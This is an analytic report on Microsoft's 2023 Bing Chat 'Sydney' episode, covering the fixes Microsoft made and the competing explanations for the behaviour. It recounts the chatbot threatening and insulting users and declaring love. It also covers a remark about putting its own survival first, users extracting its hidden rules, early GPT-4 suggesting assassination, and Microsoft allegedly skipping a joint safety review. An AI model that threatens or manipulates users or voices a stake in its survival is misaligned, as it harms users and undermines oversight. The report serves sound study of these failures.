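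Users' complaints are indirect evidence that the repairs worked. The newsletter *AI Roundup 003* reported that the Bing forum on Reddit was full of posts accusing Microsoft of "lobotomizing" the chatbot, and some users adopted the hashtag #FreeSydney. The newsletter described the change as sensible for a company of Microsoft's size, but said it took away much of what had been new about talking to Bing. Popular Science reported that other users thought the oddities had made the chatbot interesting and versatile. The repairs also made the chatbot less useful for long pieces of work, since users had to start again every five turns.

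Microsoft began to ease the caps within about five days. It promised to "bring back longer chats" and to find a responsible way to do so (Endicott, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*).

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 or 22 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
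| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's managers announced several of these steps on Twitter. Mikhail Parakhin, its head of advertising and web services, announced the limit of 100 turns a day and said that ordinary searches no longer counted towards it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Microsoft did not announce the rise to eight turns per session, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* relied on users' reports. Parakhin then explained that the limit had dropped back from eight to six because of a "regression", a software term for something that worked and has broken again, according to Digital Trends (2023). On 8 March Mehdi announced a limit of ten turns and credited the engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience". Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases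 Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported 20 turns on 31 March.

Six weeks after first imposing a cap, Microsoft had raised it to 20, above the 15 questions in its original warning. It was therefore allowing conversations of the length it had blamed for the trouble. Unless the company had decided to accept the risk, something other than the cap was by then keeping long chats under control. Ribas had tied higher caps to a better model, and the post that Endicott quotes also mentions improvements to the model, but neither source describes them.

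### More search text

Microsoft also planned to increase the grounding data fourfold. In its first-week post, it said this was for questions with direct factual answers, such as numbers from financial reports, figures like those the chatbot had invented in the launch demonstration. Microsoft could do this alone, but it took longer than the caps did. Ribas still described it as a plan when he wrote about the first two weeks.

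There is little evidence that giving the model more search text helped. Microsoft's April document still warned of unsupported answers on such figures and made no comparison with February. The change had no obvious drawback for users, although it may have left less room for the conversation, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. It was also not a remedy for hostility, since the chatbot already had the correct dates in the *Avatar* quarrel.

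### A choice of tones

Soon after it imposed the caps, Microsoft began testing a choice of tones, which it announced in *The new Bing and Edge*, its post about easing the caps. By early March the preview offered three tones. "Precise" gave shorter answers closer to search results, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" came in between. Microsoft wrote in its release notes that it wanted users to decide which behaviour suited them. It also added a counter below each reply showing how many turns users had left.

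Microsoft could have changed the system prompt for each tone, the way the software picked words from the model's predictions, or the version of the model, but it did not specify which. The settings restored some of the chattiness that the caps had removed, but only for users who chose it. They did not directly address the fault Microsoft had identified in February, that the chatbot took on the user's tone without anyone choosing it.

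In the same notes, Microsoft wrote that it had changed some chat behaviours that had "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". So some replies had been too restricted and others still too combative, or had at least seemed so to users, and Microsoft was adjusting both at once. Microsoft gave no numbers for this change either.

### The bar on talk about itself

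Popular Science reported that Microsoft added a third restriction along with the caps on 17 February, barring the chatbot from discussing itself. Microsoft did not mention this in its post on the caps. *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'*, a Bloomberg report published by ITPro Today, described the chatbot ending conversations when a user brought up feelings. Microsoft answered only that it would "continue to tune our techniques and limits" during the preview.

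According to WHYY, the chatbot now politely declined many questions, writing that it preferred not to continue the conversation and was still learning, with a praying-hands emoji. Microsoft could have made this change without OpenAI's help, through either the filters or the system prompt. A later version of the prompt reportedly included an instruction to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience.

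Popular Science expected the bar to reduce the number of answers that users might mistake for signs of a conscious mind. It seems to have done so quickly, judging by how soon users complained. But it worked by keeping the model away from the subject, and may not have changed what the model would have written about its feelings. Users also lost the chance to ask a reasonable question about the product. Microsoft evidently saw some need for such questions, because by April the suggestions it showed users included "How does Bing use AI?" and "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?"

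### How far an integrator's control reached

Microsoft could add the caps and new refusals within ten days because it needed neither permission nor a new model, so it could have had them ready on 7 February. Ending a chat after five turns takes no research, and Microsoft could have started with a low limit and raised it as it learned. Instead it set no limit, and Roose was able to send 61 messages. Microsoft could also have closed the preview until it understood the problem. It said it had not expected people to talk to a search engine this way, though OpenAI had reportedly warned it that the model was not ready.

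Microsoft had less control during a conversation. The model could follow the prompt in one message and ignore it in the next. The filters caught only the kinds of text that Microsoft had thought to list, sometimes after the user had begun reading. The caps on conversation length avoided these problems by ending conversations, including harmless ones.

To allow long conversations without hostile replies, Microsoft needed a model that behaved better without supervision, and it acknowledged this by making longer chats depend on improvements to the model. Those improvements could involve further training, which Microsoft had to either request from OpenAI or do itself under its licence. Microsoft did not say in these posts which company had made the improvements.

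## Did the behaviour come from the model, the tuning, the prompt or the length of the chats?

People offered four main explanations for Sydney in the first half of 2023. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's early GPT-4 had gone into Bing without the RLHF that ChatGPT had received. Microsoft blamed very long chats and the model's tendency to answer in the user's tone. Gwern and others also suspected the system prompt and retrieved web pages that Microsoft's software gave the model. Some of those pages were by then about Sydney. Murray Shanahan and his colleagues argued that the chatbot was playing a kind of character common in its training text.

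More than one of these explanations can be true, but each has to fit the same facts. The user who asked about *Avatar* argued but was not abusive. Von Hagen probably got his threat in the first reply of the chat. The chatbot kept returning to love after Roose had asked to change the subject. Users complained of similar behaviour in November 2022, before there was press coverage for the chatbot to find. ChatGPT had far more users but no comparable reputation.

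### The argument that Bing's model had skipped RLHF

Gwern posted his argument in an online discussion. Willison linked to it on 19 February 2023 in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and called it speculation that fitted some of his own suspicions.

Gwern thought OpenAI and Microsoft were allies who shared as little as possible, and that OpenAI would not hand over its years of user feedback. Microsoft would then have received a copy of the model and had to turn it into a chatbot itself. A team in a hurry would choose to fine-tune the model on sample conversations, because that needs little more than a collection of good examples, while RLHF needs paid raters, a reward model and a training procedure that easily goes wrong.

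Gwern's argument that Microsoft was rushed is the weaker part. He first counted about two and a half months between the release of ChatGPT and the launch of Bing Chat, but Microsoft had had OpenAI's model since the summer. He acknowledged this in a footnote but replied that six months was still short, because OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had been developing such methods since 2016 or 2017. His reply assumes that Microsoft had to start from nothing, but the Wall Street Journal later reported, from unnamed sources, that a few Microsoft teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights, though most of the company could not.

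Gwern's evidence from the transcripts is better. Sydney repeated itself, often starting consecutive sentences with the same words, as untuned models tend to do. Human raters dislike this, so RLHF usually trains it away. Microsoft also listed repetitiveness among the faults of long chats. He also noticed that Sydney's poems were more varied than ChatGPT's and that Sydney would attempt unrhymed verse, which ChatGPT generally would not.

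Gwern also had an explanation for why the chatbot was often pleasant and then suddenly was not. Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model how good conversations go, but not how to recover from its own bad replies, because the examples contain none. In RLHF, the model writes the replies and a reward model scores them, so the training covers some of the odd situations the model creates. Gwern thought this was why ChatGPT went back to its usual manner after a strange reply, while Sydney became stranger.

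Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a 1% chance of an odd reply in each turn. The chance of at least one odd reply in *n* turns is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% after five turns, 14% after fifteen and 46% after 61, the number of messages Roose sent. If the model recovers each time, the user sees an occasional bad turn, but if it continues the pattern of its own odd reply, nearly half of all chats as long as Roose's end badly. Long chats and missing RLHF could therefore both be causes, since a fault left by missing RLHF has more chances to appear in a longer chat.

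Gwern's theory fits the contrast with ChatGPT well, as it does Roose's failure to get the chatbot off the subject of love. It is consistent with von Hagen's chat, since a set of sample dialogues would contain nothing like a question about a user who had published the chatbot's own rules. It explains less well why the chatbot was hostile or needy in particular, since a poorly tuned model could have gone wrong in many other ways.

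A model without RLHF might also be well behaved if its developer had used another method that worked as well. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude with feedback from an AI model in place of much of the human feedback. The important question is how much training of any such kind the Bing model had received by 7 February.

### The conflicting statements about tuning

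Gwern later added to his post that his view had been confirmed, but only part of it had. He had guessed that the model was GPT-4, then wavered after an anonymous tip that it was not. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that it was an early version of GPT-4, but did not say how it had been trained.

Gwern took the Wall Street Journal's report as further proof. In it, unnamed sources said OpenAI had warned about a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 that had not had more training. This supports the view that the model was unfinished. "More training" could well mean RLHF, but the passage he quoted does not mention it, and the model may already have had some.

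Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new models, said in a public presentation that the company was "partnering with OpenAI to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". Her statement is the clearest indication that both companies worked on the tuning, which was unclear from Microsoft's phrase "customized for search". She also described the simulated conversations and automatic labelling that Microsoft used to find harmful replies, but did not mention RLHF.

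Gwern thought this omission significant, because RLHF would have been the hardest part of the work. But it is weak evidence, because OpenAI counted RLHF as a kind of fine-tuning and Bird was explaining the product to a general audience. Gwern also inferred that the model could not have had RLHF, because it was able to hold "thousands" of harmful conversations in Microsoft's simulator. But Bird said that one copy of the model, playing a hostile user, held thousands of *potentially* harmful conversations with Bing. She did not say how often Bing gave a harmful answer.

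On 1 March, a Twitter user asked Parakhin what the new choice of tones changed. He answered that there were several changes, "including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." This first-hand statement shows that some of Bing's models had been through RLHF by three weeks after the launch. Gwern read it as a sign that the earlier models had not, since otherwise Parakhin would have had no reason to mention RLHF as a difference. His answer could equally mean that every version had RLHF and that Microsoft had varied it for each tone.

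Charles Duhigg's December 2023 New Yorker article contradicts Gwern more directly. He wrote that Microsoft's responsible-AI division was among the first in the company to receive GPT-4. One of its testers told the model to play a sexual predator talking to a twelve-year-old, and it did so convincingly enough that Bird ordered new safeguards. He then described RLHF by name, saying that hundreds of workers around the world made hundreds of thousands of comparisons between answers from Microsoft's version of the model. The model learned, for instance, to answer cautiously when asked about twelve-year-olds and condoms.

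Gwern admitted he did not know how to reconcile this with his view. He thought it most likely that the Microsoft sources, or Duhigg, had the order wrong and the RLHF came after Sydney. He said Microsoft might also have done RLHF before the launch, but so badly that nobody noticed.

The suggestion about the order is worth taking seriously because Duhigg's article is mainly about Microsoft's Office Copilots, assistants for programs such as Word, which selected companies began to receive in the spring of 2023. He describes early testing and then RLHF, but he doesn't date the RLHF in that passage. It could have been part of the work on Bing in the autumn of 2022 or on the Copilots after Sydney. His account drew heavily on Microsoft executives, who had an interest in presenting their safety work as thorough. Gwern was an outsider and had already committed himself to the opposite view.

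Both sides could be partly right. Gwern guessed that if Microsoft had received a model trained with RLHF and then fine-tuned it on ordinary sample dialogues, the fine-tuning might have undone much of the RLHF. He knew of no case in which anyone had tried this.

"Under-tuned" is a fair description of the Bing model, but the evidence does not establish that it had no RLHF. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on further work before releasing it under its own name. Microsoft launched Bing Chat five weeks before that release, using a version of GPT-4 that it had separately adapted to search. The Bing model almost certainly missed some of OpenAI's work, but nobody has published how much.

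### What early GPT-4 was like

The best outside witness to the early model is Nathan Labenz, who tested it for OpenAI almost full-time for two months. His company, Waymark, used OpenAI's models to write video advertisements, and in late August 2022 he heard that customers would get a preview of the next model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast recorded about two weeks after GPT-4's release, he called the early model "totally amoral". When he asked it how to kill as many people as possible, it gave him suggestions, and he could then question it about the details for ten rounds.

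In his most relevant test, Labenz told the model he was worried about the speed of AI progress and asked what one person could do to slow it down. It first proposed raising awareness and writing articles. He replied that this was too slow and hinted that he was agitated and ready to do something dramatic. The model then recommended targeted assassination, which he had not mentioned. When he asked whom to target, it gave names and reasons. He compared this with Bing, where the first few exchanges could be friendly before the conversation turned dark.

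The early model that Labenz describes gave users whatever they seemed to want, however terrible. He does not report that it insulted him, refused to admit an error, threatened him or declared its love. Sydney, by contrast, refused users' requests, quarrelled with them and stayed on a subject that Roose wanted to drop. A model that only tried to please would have conceded the argument over the date of *Avatar*. Labenz's account shows that the early model had little restraint and that a conversation could change its behaviour greatly in a few turns, but it does not explain the source of Sydney's hostility.

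OpenAI's own staff described behaviour closer to Sydney's. Dave Willner, then its head of trust and safety, told a journalist that the model fresh from training "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror", and could encourage self-harm in a user who was considering it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, recalled that when someone asked how to persuade a person to date them, the model could suggest "crazy, manipulative things". Hundreds of human testers then rated the model's answers to steer it towards safer ones. The mirroring Willner described is nearly the same as the fault Microsoft found in Bing, which suggests that it came with the model and that further training reduced it.

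OpenAI documented the difference too, in the GPT-4 system card, a safety report published with the model that compares an early version with the one it launched. Labenz drew attention to one example in OpenAI's published material, an email written by the model that threatened somebody with gang rape. But both versions in that comparison were OpenAI's, while Microsoft had also worked on the one in Bing.

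Labenz's account also complicates Gwern's theory, because he thought the early model had already had RLHF. He called it "naive" RLHF, meaning training that rewards whatever users rate highly and adds nothing to make the model refuse. He suspected that this made it more dangerous than a base model, from which harmful instructions are harder to extract. He inferred the training from the model's behaviour, since OpenAI told its testers almost nothing about it. Whether Microsoft received the version he used is also uncertain. If it did, and he was right about the training, Sydney had naive RLHF rather than none.

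### Long chats and a borrowed tone

On Twitter, Parakhin was more specific than Microsoft's first-week post about how long chats confused the model. A chatbot's model receives the conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's words from its own. Parakhin wrote that long chats had a "tagging issue" that made the model mix up who had written what and continue the pattern. If the text so far was an argument, the most likely continuation was more argument. In another post, he described users who wrote very rude messages for several turns, until the model began predicting what the user would write next instead of replying.

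Such a mix-up between speakers could produce rudeness, but it does not fit the published cases very well. The chatbot had the two roles right when it scolded the *Avatar* user and praised itself, and when it told Roose that he did not love his spouse. Mix-ups may have happened in chats that users never published, though Parakhin was replying to complaints about particular chats.

Mirroring explains some of the cases better than others. Von Hagen asked a combative question and got a combative answer, and Roose offered friendship and trust before he got a declaration of love. But the *Avatar* user only insisted on the date and got insults. Roose's later messages were uncomfortable and evasive, and a chatbot that mirrored them would have backed off. It is more plausible that in his case the model was copying its own earlier replies. Each declaration of love became part of the text it had to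 continue, and after a dozen of them another one was the most likely next reply.

Kevin Scott made a related claim about Roose's conversation, saying that the further a user tries to tease the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This fairly describes the first half of the conversation but leaves out the second, when Roose tried to steer the chatbot back to reality without success.

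The length of the chats is unlikely to have been the whole cause, because the warning to von Hagen probably came in a first reply. Labenz also found that early GPT-4 stayed coherent through ten rounds of a medical or legal consultation. His version could take in about 8,000 tokens, or fragments of words, which he estimated at about 45 minutes of continuous talk. If Bing's model had a similar limit, Roose's two-hour chat may have exceeded it. The mild opening would then have dropped out of the model's input, leaving mostly the talk of shadow selves and love. Microsoft did not publish the limit it used.

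Parakhin conceded that Microsoft had found the drift in long chats only recently, because most people stopped after one to three turns. This fits the company's account of what it had failed to test. Microsoft also had reasons to prefer chat length as the explanation. It could fix the problem at once by shortening chats, and its use of the word "provoked" in its first-week post shifted some of the blame to users. When it allowed 20 turns again at the end of March, some of its models had been through RLHF, by Parakhin's account. If chats of that length were calmer by then, better training is a likely reason, but Microsoft had also changed the prompts and restricted certain subjects in the same weeks.

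### The prompt, the search results and the name

Microsoft wrote its rules in the third person, as a description of somebody called Sydney. A model that continues text can treat such a description as the start of a script. McGregor argues that if a prompt described Sydney as a one-armed German astronaut, the model would combine what it had learned about astronauts, Germans and people with one arm. By this reasoning, Microsoft's prompt gave the model a character with a name, secrets to keep and rules that nobody could change, and the model could make a guarded or defensive personality out of that. But the rules also called for positive and entertaining replies, and none of them called for hostility.

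The published prompt may have been incomplete. Microsoft confirmed that its rules were genuine, but this did not settle whether they were the whole prompt. Parakhin hinted on Twitter that the real one would contain "few-shots", short sample exchanges that show the model how to reply. A user in the discussion of Gwern's post reported extracting one, a conversation with someone labelled "Human A". If the samples had a lively or teasing tone, they would have influenced the chatbot more than a rule about being positive, but nobody outside the companies can check what was in them.

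The name may have been in the weights as well as in the prompt. *Sydney (Microsoft Prometheus)*, a Wikipedia article by a single author, states that the model had internalised the code name during training and that Microsoft used the prompt to suppress it. Gwern made the same argument, and thought that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues containing the name and had not had time to remove it. This would help to explain why telling the chatbot to call itself Bing worked so poorly, since a new prompt could not remove a name the model had learned in training.

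Search results were the other text that Microsoft supplied. Gwern described a loop in which users posted the chatbot's strangest replies, Bing indexed the posts, and the chatbot read about itself whenever someone asked about Sydney. He reported that by 16 February Bing was retrieving his own comments. Roose's transcript from two days earlier suggests the chatbot was already reading about itself. When Roose mentioned that its code name had been widely reported and asked for its instructions, the chatbot answered that hackers had tricked it and leaked some of them online. Roose had not mentioned hackers or a leak, so the detail probably came from a search, though the model could have guessed it. The reply to von Hagen certainly drew on the web, since it mentioned his posts about the rules.

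In both chats, Bing's search gave the chatbot material for a grievance. Search may also have contributed when O'Brien asked the chatbot about its mistakes and it complained about the news coverage. But search cannot have started the behaviour. The film quarrel was about a release date, and Fortune (2023) noted that Sydney had apparently misbehaved in November 2022, months before anyone was writing about it. Search also had the opposite effect in ordinary use, as it did when Roose asked about rakes.

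### Which character, and who chose it

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and his colleagues, discusses von Hagen's exchange with the chatbot about survival, in which it justified putting itself first by saying it had a duty to serve Bing Chat's users. Shanahan and his colleagues argue that readers should not infer from this that the system wants to survive, because its training text is full of people and fictional machines who do not want to die, and a model prompted with humanlike dialogue will play such a part. More precisely, they say, the model simulates a "superposition" of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

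The role-play account explains the content of Sydney's replies better than the others do, because jealous lovers, captive machines and people who will not admit a mistake are all familiar figures on the internet. It also explains why the chatbot could be polite to one person and menacing to another on the same day. But it fits every transcript, including the harmless ones. ChatGPT was also playing a character, a courteous assistant, and kept to it far more reliably. Role-play alone does not explain why Sydney's character was less stable, and the amount of tuning is the obvious candidate.

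Shanahan and his colleagues cite experiments by Perez and others (2022) in which certain forms of RLHF made models *more* likely to express a desire for self-preservation. This is evidence against a simple version of Gwern's theory, because more RLHF would not necessarily have prevented the remark about survival, although it might have stopped the insults.

Parakhin, who had left Microsoft for the e-commerce company Shopify, told the podcast Latent Space in April 2026 that Sydney's personality "wasn't by accident" and had not been entirely emergent. He said his team had put much effort into what he called personality shaping, a lesson he had brought from work on the Russian company Yandex's voice assistant, Alice. They had learned that a chatbot should be polite but slightly on edge, because this "draws people in".

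His account should carry some weight, because he was close to the work and admitted something Microsoft had not mentioned in 2023, when it described the tone as unintended. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft wanted a mildly edgy chatbot and got a much edgier one. But he was speaking from memory, and with some pride, about a product that many people remembered fondly. He did not say whether his team had shaped the personality through the prompt, the sample dialogues or further training.

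In the same interview Parakhin said that Microsoft first released Sydney in India, and that the first version ran on Turing Megatron, a language model Microsoft had built with Nvidia, rather than on an OpenAI model. He said some users thought people were typing the answers as a prank, and some complained that the chatbot was gaslighting them. But in February 2023 he had written that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The two statements conflict unless "this type" meant threats and declarations of love but not gaslighting.

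If the later recollection is right, Microsoft changed the underlying model but kept the product, and users complained of the same kind of fault with both models. That would be the closest thing to a controlled test in the episode, and it would count against any explanation that depends entirely on GPT-4. It would not rule out GPT-4 as a cause, because Turing Megatron was a weaker system and may have invented and defended falsehoods for different reasons. It is also unclear which model users were complaining about in November 2022, when Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's.

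### Experiments on later models

Researchers have since found ways to study a model's character by examining its internal activity. Anthropic's work on persona vectors is the most relevant to Sydney. A language model represents each point in the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a personality trait corresponds to a direction among these numbers. Software can find this direction automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

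The researchers can then do two things with it. They can add the direction to the activations while the model is writing, which gives

h′ = h + αv

where *h* is the original list of numbers, *v* is the direction for the trait and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* makes the trait stronger and a negative one suppresses it, without any retraining. They can also measure how far the activations already point along *v*, and so monitor the trait as a conversation goes on.

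The same measurement works on training data. For each example in a fine-tuning set, the researchers calculate how far its activations differ from the base model's along the direction for a trait. A large difference marks the example as likely to change the model's character. According to the textbook, this catches examples that ordinary content filters miss, and fine-tuning can have unwanted side effects on behaviour. Later work at Anthropic, on what it calls the "assistant axis", deals with how a model's character drifts over long conversations.

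These methods make it more credible that Microsoft's fine-tuning made the model's character unpleasant, even if the training dialogues contained nothing offensive. Parakhin's edgy samples would be a plausible cause, if they were part of the training. Bird's tests used automatic labels to look for harmful replies and might have missed a gradual change in temperament.

But the experiments cannot establish that this happened. They require the model's weights, and the data test also requires the examples used in tuning, while the published record of Sydney contains only text. A researcher could feed Roose's 61 messages to a current model and track its activations turn by turn, but the results would describe that model, which was trained differently and would lack Microsoft's prompt, sample dialogues and search results. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could run the experiments on the original system,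 if they kept a copy.

### What would settle the question

The behaviour most likely had several causes. Microsoft put an early GPT-4, with less training in how to behave than the version OpenAI later released, into a product it had tried to make engaging and slightly edgy. When a conversation became strange, the model probably drew on familiar human and fictional behaviour, and its own earlier replies then kept it behaving that way. The web pages it retrieved probably made this worse when the subject was Sydney itself. The role of RLHF is the least certain, and it matters most for deciding how much of the fault lay in OpenAI's model and how much in Microsoft's adaptation of it.

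| Explanation | What would follow if it is right | Company it points to | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no RLHF before launch | The same prompt and chats would go wrong much less often with the GPT-4 released in March | Both: OpenAI supplied the model, and Microsoft tuned and launched it | Training records for the version live on 7 February; a rerun of the published chats on both versions |
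| Long chats and mirrored tone | Hostile replies would be rare in the first few turns and rise with length and with rude users | Microsoft, which set the length of chats and assembled the text the model saw; OpenAI for the tendency to mirror | Microsoft's logs, with the rate of hostile replies for each turn |
| System prompt and retrieved pages | The behaviour would fade with the prompt removed or with search turned off | Microsoft | The full prompt, including any sample exchanges; a test with each part removed in turn |
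| A character from the training text | Other models with similar pretraining would play similar parts unless tuning held them to one | OpenAI for the pretraining; whoever did the tuning for the weak hold on one character | A comparison of the base model with each tuned version on the same chats |
| A personality that Microsoft shaped | Instructions or training examples would reward an edgy tone, and earlier versions on other models would show it too | Microsoft | Microsoft's design documents and tuning data; logs from the trials in India |

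## Did Microsoft go around the two companies' joint safety review?

OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to review powerful models together before releasing them. Several former OpenAI insiders, including one of its directors, have claimed that Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 to users in India in late 2022 without the joint review board's approval. They are probably right, because Microsoft reportedly confirmed the test after first denying it. There is no comparable evidence that Microsoft skipped the review before the public launch on 7 February 2023, although neither company has published a record of the board approving the launch.

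### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The fullest public description of the Deployment Safety Board comes from Microsoft, in the paper it wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an archived copy, dates the paper to 26 October 2023, about a year after the disputed test. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation" that might have required them. According to the paper, a review went roughly as follows:

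1. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needed a review.
2. A model that reached a threshold went to review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product like Bing.
3. Staff prepared documents recording how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and on OpenAI's experience, and used adversarial testing and outside evaluators "as appropriate".
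4. The joint board reviewed the model, which included finding out what it was capable of.
5. Microsoft then checked the finished product by itself, to see whether the safeguards it had added were working.

It is unclear from Microsoft's description how much power the board had. Microsoft did not give the thresholds, name the members or explain what happened when the two sides disagreed. It called the thresholds a "trigger" for a review, but did not say that a model needed the board's approval or that the board could stop a launch. The people who later described the India test complained that it lacked approval, so some staff, at least at OpenAI, evidently thought the board had to agree.

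As Microsoft described the rule in 2023, it would have covered a trial with real users in India, since the trial was either the model's first release or its deployment in a product. Microsoft might have argued that a small trial is testing, which comes before any release. But it also called the people in its February 2023 public preview "testers", and there were soon a million of them, so a rule that exempted testing would have exempted most of what Microsoft did with the model that winter.

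The rule may have been looser in 2022 than when Microsoft wrote it down for the summit. Microsoft acknowledged in the paper that it was still refining the process. Microsoft did not mention any model that had reached users without a review.

### The complaints of November and December 2022

Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune article, quotes the replies Gupta shared. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered "You cannot report me to anyone" and said nobody would listen. When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt".

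The person answering questions for Microsoft on the forum did not know what the post was about and asked whether it concerned a Bing issue, according to the news site Semafor. Another user wrote that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely".

A second exchange in the thread, from 5 December, resembles the *Avatar* quarrel more closely. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes a user who told the chatbot that Elon Musk owned Twitter, which he had bought in October. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still in charge and accused the user of spreading disinformation. In both exchanges, it relied on outdated information and treated the correction as misconduct.

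Neither Fortune nor Futurism, which published Al-Sibai's article, could confirm that the replies were authentic. But the posts are better evidence than their anonymity might suggest. Gupta wrote eleven weeks before the launch, when there were no news reports of hostile Bing replies to copy, as there were by late February 2023. Microsoft also owned the forum and could have disputed the dates. When Fortune asked about the exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and referred the magazine to Jordi Ribas's post about the first two weeks of the preview.

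Few people outside India noticed the thread until Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, pointed it out on the social network Mastodon on 20 February 2023. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in his newsletter that at first he thought it was a hoax. He found it hard to believe that Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had launched it anyway.

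Microsoft may not have known in the sense Marcus meant. Mikhail Parakhin wrote that a year of trials had drawn no such complaints. Those trials were mostly in India and Indonesia, and he said his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. According to Semafor, he later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. That is understandable, since a handful of posts on a general support forum is easy to overlook. Semafor's writer forgave him for that but not for being surprised, because Microsoft had to withdraw its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist abuse.

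The thread also counts against a defence Microsoft was making that month. Kevin Scott told Roose that problems like those in their conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had been running a trial with real users for at least a year, and the trial had led to a complaint about the same kind of hostility, posted on Microsoft's own website. The failure in this case was that nobody passed the complaint to the people preparing the launch.

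### Which model the complainants met

Microsoft answered questions about the thread with nearly the same sentence each time. Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was the former code name of a chat feature that ran on "earlier models" and that the company had started testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft gave Semafor a similar statement, but told Futurism only that testing had started "more than a year ago", without mentioning India.

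These statements all describe how the tests began, and none identifies the model that answered Gupta two years later. A reader would naturally have concluded that the rude replies came from an older system rather than the powerful new model in Bing. If Microsoft was already testing an early GPT-4 in India by 2022, the statement was misleading about that year, though accurate about 2020.

Parakhin wrote on Twitter that the chatbot had developed by "gradual iterations", starting on Turing Megatron and ending on "the best model OpenAI has produced to date". His account is hard to reconcile with the company's dates. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Turing Megatron in October 2021, so a chatbot that people were using in late 2020 probably ran on something older. Parakhin's "year" of tests would have begun around early 2022. The company may have been counting an earlier chat feature that he did not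 regard as Sydney.

The model in India changed at least once before February 2023, but it is unclear whether it had changed to GPT-4 by late November 2022. It could have, since Microsoft had received OpenAI's new model by the summer and was building it into Bing by the autumn. The people who later described an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India said it happened before the public launch, and a summary of the New Yorker's reporting dates it to 2022.

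The complaints do not establish which model the chatbot was running. Any model whose training data ended before October 2022 could have been wrong about who ran Twitter. The chatbot's hostile style resembles Sydney's in February 2023, but Parakhin has since recalled that users accused the chatbot of gaslighting them when it ran on Turing Megatron.

Proof that Microsoft was running GPT-4 in India on 23 November would not establish that Gupta had been talking to it, because companies often give a new version to some users and keep the rest on the old one for comparison. Microsoft did this with Bing Chat in March 2023, when Parakhin wrote that 90% of users should be seeing the new choice of tones while the others were still in a control group. Only Microsoft's logs could match a particular forum post to a model.

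The complaints and the allegation about the joint board are therefore separate pieces of evidence. The complaints show that a chatbot called Sydney was insulting people in 2022, but not that it ran on GPT-4. The allegation is about GPT-4 and does not depend on whether the model insulted anyone.

### The claims of an unapproved test

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance division in April 2024, made the first public claim that June in a New York Times article by Roose, the columnist whom Sydney had urged to leave his wife. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his one concrete accusation in the article was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it.

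In that form the claim was weak, because it rested on what colleagues believed. But Kokotajlo had been willing to lose his vested shares to be free to make it. In his statement of 4 June 2024, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he says he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although the paperwork made clear that refusing would cost him those shares. He and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies also published an open letter arguing that the companies hold a great deal of private information about how adequate their safeguards are and have only weak obligations to share it. If he was right about Bing, what he described was a good example of this, because the public had not heard about it for well over a year.

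The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller version in March 2025, in an article by Keach Hagey about the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI's directors, who had dismissed him, form a different board from the joint Deployment Safety Board, and some retellings run the two together. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays two claims from Hagey's article:

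- Microsoft had released a test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint safety board.
- Nobody had informed OpenAI's directors. One independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

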